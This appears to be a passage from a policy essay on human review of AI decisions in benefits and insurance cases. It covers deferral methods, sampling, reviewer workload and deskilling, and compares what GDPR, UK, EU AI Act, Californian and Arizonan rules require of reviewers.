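Deferral means passing a case from the AI system to a person instead of letting the system decide it. The obvious method is to defer a case when the system has low confidence. To judge confidence, the office might use a probability that the system outputs, or run the system twice and defer the case if the answers differ.

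This method misses errors that the system makes confidently. Jurayj and colleagues tried accepting an answer only when two separate runs agreed. With GPT-5, this deferred 18 of the 100 tax cases and reduced the wrong answers from 24 to 9, but those nine were still 11% of the answers that the office would have accepted without review. With o3, the two runs agreed on 58 cases and were wrong in 17 of them, or 29%. When o3's second answer came from a program, 16% of the agreed answers were wrong. The same change made almost no difference for GPT-5.

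Claude's seven mistakes in the spacecraft test are a more extreme example. Since it was wrong every time, comparing repeated answers would probably not have led the office to defer any of them. A program that contains last year's threshold is worse still, because it doesn't report any uncertainty. Confidence shows how settled an answer is, but a settled answer can still be wrong if the system has the wrong rule or a false fact.

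An office can also refer cases to a reviewer based on what is at stake. If a mistake would leave a household without food or return someone to a country where they are in danger, a person should review the case even when the system's confidence is high. This reduces harm where errors are worst, but it doesn't find errors in other cases.

Software can easily detect missing documents if the office has listed what each kind of claim requires. It would send the woman's claim to a caseworker because proof of the taxi fares hadn't arrived. It wouldn't send the asylum applicant's claim, because his transcript is on file and only the summary leaves out the second detention.

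Signs of an exception require more thought. They might include returned post, an applicant who has suddenly stopped replying, the word "hospital" or "fire" in a note, or two documents with different dates of birth. A list of these signs will flag many ordinary cases, and it can't include a circumstance that nobody has thought of, but it can point a reviewer to a case that the system would have refused with complete confidence.

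Some evidence suggests that reviewers prefer this kind of selection. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's known weaknesses or concentrating on borderline grades. These reports describe how the work felt and don't establish that participants caught more errors that way.

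Random sampling finds errors that no one expected. If reviewers check a random 2% of the cases that the system would otherwise settle, they will directly correct only about 2% of its mistakes. But if the sample reveals, for example, that the system has started to use the wrong age limit, the office can correct every case with the same fault. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban make a similar point about an AI system that regularly underestimates how much home care people with cerebral palsy need. Staff with the authority to change the system should fix it, so that caseworkers don't have to correct the same error one case at a time.

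### Letting AI approve but not refuse

Some offices could let AI approve applications on its own while requiring a person to make every refusal. Laws that reserve certain medical refusals for clinicians follow the same idea. The main benefit is that a household can't lose its food assistance only because software misread a document. Applicants with straightforward claims also get an answer sooner, and reviewers have more time for everyone else.

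This doesn't guarantee that refusals will be right. A reviewer who knows the software has approved all the easy cases may assume that anyone left is probably ineligible, and a tired one may sign those refusals without reading them. Delay can have much the same effect as refusal. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban suggest that agencies consider presuming approval when they can't review the system's work in time. That would protect applicants from a backlog but would also lead to some wrongful approvals.

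The design also fails if "approve" is defined too broadly. The woman with the taxi receipts may qualify for SNAP with or without her medical deduction. If the software approves her application but leaves out the deduction, the office will record an approval even though she receives less than she should. The software should therefore approve an application on its own only when it grants the full amount the rules could allow on the facts claimed. Any smaller amount is a partial refusal and should go to a person.

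Wrongful approvals cost public money and can hurt the people who receive them. An extra $200 a month becomes a debt of $2,400 after a year, and the agency may demand it back from someone who has already spent it on food. These mistakes are also hard to discover, because people rarely appeal an approval. And if applicants learn that software approves any claim with a certain answer on the form, some will give that answer even if it is false. Approve-only software is safest when it relies on facts the office has verified from another source, when the sums are modest, and when the office can correct a mistake early without punishing an honest applicant.

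### How much time this could free

Suppose an office has 10,000 cases and ten reviewers with 160 hours each, about a month's work. If they review every case, they have 9.6 minutes for each. If AI instead approves 7,500 clear cases by itself and reviewers check 2% of those, they have 150 checks plus the other 2,500 cases. That makes 2,650 cases to review, with about 36 minutes for each.

Whether applicants are safer depends on how many of the 7,500 approvals are wrong. This example assumes that the system's outputs contain 800 errors in total. Reviewers catch 40% of the errors in the cases they review if they have 9.6 minutes per case, and 70% if they have 36 minutes. Either way, they wrongly change 1% of the correct outputs. These rates are invented. If reviewers spend 9.6 minutes on every case, 572 errors remain. The table shows what happens if AI settles the 7,500 cases instead. It doesn't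 account for the few mistakes that the sample would correct.

| Share of the 7,500 approvals that are wrong | Wrong approvals | Errors left in the other 2,500 cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75 | 235 | 310 |
| 4% | 300 | 170 | 470 |
| 8% | 600 | 83 | 683 |

At 1%, the new arrangement removes nearly half the errors that would otherwise remain. At 8%, the "clear" cases are no more accurate than the rest, and the office makes more mistakes than before, even though its reviewers have nearly four times as long for each case. The two arrangements produce the same number of errors at about 5.9%. An office that considers wrongful approvals less harmful than wrongful refusals could accept a higher rate, provided it has counted the harm of later debts.

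So the office needs to check that the 7,500 cases really are clear by comparing approvals with the original documents. If reviewers check a sample of 150 and find no errors, a true error rate above about 2% is unlikely, but 2% would still be 150 wrong approvals a month. The sample could also miss a fault that affects only a small group. If 75 of the approvals involve a rare kind of income, the sample will probably include only one or two of them. The office should sample unusual groups more heavily and combine the results of several months.

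Comparing 9.6 minutes with 36 may also overstate the gain, because reviewers probably never spent the same time on every case. If they spent four minutes on each of the 7,500 easy cases, they already had about 26 minutes for each of the others. An increase from 26 to 36 minutes is useful, but it may not raise the catch rate from 40% to 70%.

Most importantly, the reviewers have to keep the time saved. A manager could keep fewer than three reviewers, enough to give the 2,650 cases the old 9.6 minutes each, and dismiss the other reviewers. The office would save money, but the difficult cases would get no more attention than before, and the 7,500 approvals would get almost none. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban warn that agencies often adopt AI because they are short of resources, and that the cost of proper oversight will probably offset some of the savings they hope for.

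### What a deferred case should contain

Extra time helps little if the reviewer spends it looking for papers. When the software passes on the woman's claim, the caseworker should receive:

- the original documents, including the birth certificate and the form as the woman filled it in, next to any facts that the software extracted from them
- the passage of the rule that applies, with its exceptions, its source and the dates between which it is in force
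- a note of what is missing or contradictory, such as "no proof of taxi fares by the deadline, no reply to the reminder"
- the woman's telephone number and preferred language, and the name of anyone she has authorised to speak for her

The first item matters because the software may have misread the document. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban also say that staff should have the applicant's raw data wherever possible, and should see the AI's information alongside other information so that they don't give it too much weight. They would also show staff the factors behind the AI's output, how much each one counted, how confident the system is and what that confidence level means. These details are useful if they tell the caseworker where to look, but a list of 30 weighted factors might only use up the time she needs for the phone call.

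The file should also give the reason for the deferral without recommending a refusal. A caseworker who reads "No proof of taxi fares" is likely to ask why the proof is missing. If she reads "Refuse: no proof of taxi fares" instead, she can accept the refusal without asking, and the experiments with doctors suggest that some people in her position would.

### Keeping reviewers able to do the work

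If AI settles all the routine cases, reviewers may gradually lose the skills they need for the difficult ones. Faas and colleagues list this loss of skill among the unintended effects of AI-based automation. A caseworker learns what an ordinary claim looks like by handling hundreds of them, which helps her notice an odd one. In the capacity example, each reviewer used to handle about 750 clear cases a month and now sees only the 15 in the sample.

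New staff are a greater concern than experienced ones, because they may never learn to decide a case without the system. The same concern arose about people hired at the Allegheny County hotline after the county adopted its tool. In an office with turnover as high as the Home Office's, hardly anyone who had worked without the system would remain after a few years.

The random sample can help with this too. Reviewers could decide the sampled cases from the original documents, without knowing what the AI decided, and compare the results afterwards. They would practise ordinary decisions and give the office a better measure of the AI's errors. Fifteen cases a month may be too few to keep anyone in practice. If the office raised the sample from 2% to 10%, each reviewer would get 75 a month, and the time for each case would fall from 36 minutes to about 30. New caseworkers could do a larger share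 of these cases, with an experienced colleague checking their decisions.

The office also needs these skills for emergencies. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend that staff be able to return quickly to a process without AI if the system stops working or causes unexpected harm. In the example, the ten reviewers would again have 10,000 cases and 9.6 minutes for each. An office can test in advance whether its reviewers would cope by switching the system off for a day.

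## What the law requires a reviewer to know

An office that divides its work between AI and people also has to check that its reviewers meet the legal requirements. Some laws require only that a person take part in the decision. Others also require that the reviewer have the authority and competence to change it, and a few require her to look at the facts of the case. The laws rarely mention the rule she is supposed to apply.

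### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" (quoted by the UK regulator, the ICO, in *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*). The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives the refusal of a social benefit as an example. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

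European data protection authorities said in guidelines adopted in 2017, which don't bind the courts, that human involvement must be meaningful. They rejected a literal reading of Article 22, under which any human participation would be enough, even a caseworker clicking "approve" on every refusal. According to the ICO's 2019 summary of the guidance, reviewers must weigh up and interpret a recommendation and have the "authority and competence" to go against it. If someone asks for a review after an automated decision, the reviewer should also make a "thorough assessment of all the relevant data", including anything new that the person supplies, according to the European guidelines as quoted by the ICO.

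An office also has to prove that its reviewers genuinely assess the system's outputs. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the regulator warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. The second condition is needed because routine agreement proves little by itself.

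The EU's Court of Justice has extended Article 22 to some decisions that a person appears to make. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, produces scores that banks use to decide on loans. In December 2023 the court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. If a benefits agency buys recommendations from a contractor and nearly always follows them, the same reasoning could mean that the contractor legally makes the decision, even though a caseworker signs each refusal.

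A second judgment, in February 2025, requires organisations to explain to the person affected the procedure and principles they actually applied. They can't refuse simply because the method is a trade secret. This can inform the reviewer indirectly, because an applicant who learns that the system treated her as 57 can tell the office that she is 67.

Regulators enforce Article 22. In October 2026 the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* announced a fine for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts because of suspected fraud or low ratings. Uber has appealed. The Dutch authority found that these decisions were fully automated, so the case does little to settle how much a human reviewer must know.

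The article may also change. Rijo reports that the European Commission has tried to move away from the authorities' view that the article is a prohibition, which protects people whether or not they invoke it. On 21 October 2026, the member states' governments agreed their negotiating position on amending the GDPR (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026).

### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

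The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU but replaced it on 5 February 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act doesn't define "meaningful". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and a minister can specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

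The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. The rules on automation do not apply to their decisions if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An official who could override a decision but had no case file would meet this test.

ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), explains how the ICO interprets the general test. A reviewer should assess the decision while she can still affect it, and have the discretion and authority to change it. She should be trained to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and should "take into account the relevant data and factors on which the decision was based". She should do this for every decision, because spot checks leave some people without a reviewer. The organisation making the decision should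 also record how she was involved.

The guidance sets a higher standard when someone requests a review of an automated decision. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) says the reviewer should have access to "all relevant data and original facts" that the system used, and should consider any new evidence from the person affected.

In the case of the woman whose birth year the software misread, a caseworker could look at the data behind the system's recommendation before the decision, see "born 1969", and arguably have followed the guidance. The "original facts" should include her birth certificate, but the guidance mentions them only for the later review, after she has lost her deduction and had to complain.

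The refusal can still be lawful if the caseworker's involvement isn't meaningful. The agency may automate the decision if it tells the woman about it and lets her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The rules are stricter when a decision uses health data, as one about medical costs probably does. The agency then needs either the woman's explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a basis in contract or law.

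An organisation can therefore avoid these duties by claiming that its reviewers are meaningfully involved. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, notes that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support". Only 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data reported using automated decision-making in 2024. In a separate survey of organisations that use AI, 84% said they checked its outputs and 67% reported significant checking. These are the organisations' own descriptions, and they don't show whether the people checking had anything to check the outputs against. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026) points out that public bodies outside the automation rules still have other duties of review and transparency in many cases.

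The ICO consulted on the draft until the end of May 2026. The draft will inform a code of practice that courts must take into account. The code is unlikely to take effect before 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. It could close the gap if it made the original documents part of the first review too.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 mainly regulates the systems used in making decisions, rather than the decisions themselves, which the GDPR covers. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, which include assessing eligibility for public benefits, examining asylum claims, and assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't expressly include insurers' decisions on individual claims.

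Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, "correctly interpret" its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act names explicitly. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them.

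Most of this knowledge is about the AI system. A caseworker could take a course on its error rates, learn about automation bias and know where the override button is, and still see only "medical travel not deductible". Neither article expressly gives the reviewer access to the applicant's file or the benefits manual. A lawyer could still argue that nobody can effectively oversee a refusal without seeing the birth certificate, and the condition of epistemic access that Sterz and colleagues set out would support her. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, a critique of how people use the phrase "human in the loop", also find that the legal meaning of effective oversight isn't yet clear.

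The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. Before an organisation acts on a match, Article 14 generally requires at least two competent people to verify it separately. Legislators could have required a similar check before a benefits refusal, such as checking against the original document.

The EU has postponed the Act's high-risk duties, which gives organisations more time to prepare. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and asylum, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Society for Computers and Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* gives 29 June 2026 as the date the EU adopted the amendment that postponed them.

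### Doctors who refuse treatment

Two American states have written rules for one kind of reviewer, the clinician who decides whether an insurer should refuse care as medically unnecessary. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on this ground. Only a licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may make the decision. That person must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

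Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to personally review a refusal based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and can't rely solely on a recommendation from another source. The Arizona law is less specific than California's about what the director must read.

Neither law clearly settles whether a reviewer may read an AI summary instead of the full medical file. An insurer could argue that a doctor who read the summary has considered the patient's history. But if the summary left out the failed treatment that made the new one necessary, she decided without knowing why the patient needed it. The purpose of the Californian rule supports interpreting it to require that reviewers consult the record itself, at least before a refusal, but a court might disagree.

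It is easier to show that a reviewer broke the rule than that she followed it. If the doctor who has an hour for 50 proposed refusals signs 44 of them without opening the files, she has broken California's rule in those cases, and the insurer can see this in its access log. A log that shows all 50 files open for ten minutes each is better evidence of compliance, but it doesn't prove that she read them. The insurer could also ask her to write down the fact that decided each case and the page of the record where she found it. To find out whether she would notice a wrong recommendation, the insurer would have to test her with planted errors.

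### Would seeing only the output be enough?

The table compares what each law requires and shows how those requirements apply to a reviewer who sees only the output but can override it. The last column assumes that the law covers her decision.

| Law | Central test | Authority and competence | Facts of the case | Would this reviewer satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decision not "based solely on automated processing" | In guidelines | In guidelines | Perhaps on the bare text, but not under the guidelines |
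| UK, general rule | "meaningful human involvement" | In draft guidance | In draft guidance | Probably not |
| UK, intelligence services | An "opportunity" to influence the decision | Power to influence it only | Not required | Yes |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Effective oversight by people with "competence, training and authority" | Required | Not expressly required | Unclear |
| California, SB 1120 | Clinician reviews and considers the patient's history and circumstances | Required | Required | No |
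| Arizona, HB 2175 | Medical director reviews personally and uses independent judgement | Required | Implied | Probably not |

None of these laws governs a food-assistance claim in Georgia, but they can be compared using the case of the woman with the taxi receipts. If the software misread her birth year, California's approach would help most, because it would have the caseworker check the woman's own records. The UK guidance would help if "relevant data" means the certificate rather than the software's reading of it.

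If the software applied the wrong age limit, the caseworker needs the manual, not the woman's papers. Data protection law does little to help, because it mainly covers information about people rather than the content of benefits rules. The ICO wants reviewers to understand the system's logic, which might lead a caseworker to ask what age limit it uses but wouldn't tell her the correct one. California and Arizona address the problem indirectly by requiring a clinician, who brings medical knowledge. The Los Angeles experiment showed that a caseworker's job title doesn't guarantee that she knows the rules. Benefits law requires the agency to apply the correct rule whatever its caseworker knows, but the woman may have to appeal before it does.

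Neither the papers nor the manual mentions the hospital stay. The European guidelines and the UK rules let people add missing information, but mainly after an automated decision. A law meant to help the caseworker catch this mistake would have to let the woman explain her late reply before the agency refused her.

### Green's case against oversight rules

More precise wording may not be enough if people can't do what the law asks. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws, proposals and policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed the official's discretion and seven called for meaningful human input. Green argues that there is no good evidence for any of these approaches.

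Restrictions on solely automated decisions are the easiest to get around, because a nominal reviewer satisfies their wording. Discretion gives an official real power, but Green cites experiments in which people judged an algorithm's accuracy badly and tended to override it in the wrong cases. Rules on meaningful input require more of the reviewer, who must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information. Green also doubts that people can reliably do this.

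His second objection is that such rules make faulty systems easier to adopt. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed judges to use risk scores in sentencing partly because the judges kept their discretion. Allegheny County defended its child welfare tool by pointing to workers' willingness to use their own discretion. If officials can't correct the tool, requiring their review answers critics without protecting anyone. It also gives the agency and the vendor someone to blame when a decision goes wrong.

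Wilson and colleagues take up this argument and cite a later review of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. This loss appeared when the AI was better than the people. When it was not, the combination did better than either alone. This suggests that review could become less useful as systems improve.

Whether review works depends on what reviewers know. The evidence doesn't prove that review can't work, but it is strong enough that a legislature shouldn't assume it does. In the Allegheny County study, which Green acknowledges, hotline workers had the call and the family's records, while the Los Angeles caseworkers had only their memory. Many oversight rules would treat these two groups alike.

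Green would still allow governments to use algorithms and human oversight, but he proposes that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for important decisions. The agency would have to present evidence that the planned form of oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. It would publish this justification and could go ahead only after public review and approval. If the evidence were too weak, the agency couldn't use the algorithm, even with a reviewer.

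This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, because it chooses the system and controls what reviewers see. But whenever the evidence is uncertain, it favours the existing process, which may be bad. Applicants could spend years with caseworkers who misremember the rules while the agency gathers proof that a tool would help. A limited trial in which nobody loses a benefit because of the tool would reduce that harm. Approval before adoption also isn't enough, because a system can change afterwards, as a language model did between two tests a month apart. The agency would have to repeat its tests, and it would lose its permission if reviewers stopped catching errors.

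A defender of oversight rules can reply that the rules do more than catch errors. Someone about to lose her food assistance may reasonably want to speak to a person, and to have that person answer for the decision, even if the conversation seldom changes the result. Green's evidence about overrides doesn't refute this, because it measures accuracy.

But the reply supports a different rule from most of those in the table. An official who approves a refusal without contacting the applicant hasn't given her a hearing. If human review is meant to give her a hearing, the law should require the agency to hear her before it refuses her, and require the official to consider what she says. If it is meant to ensure responsibility, the agency should answer for any mistake that its caseworker couldn't have found from the information the agency provided.
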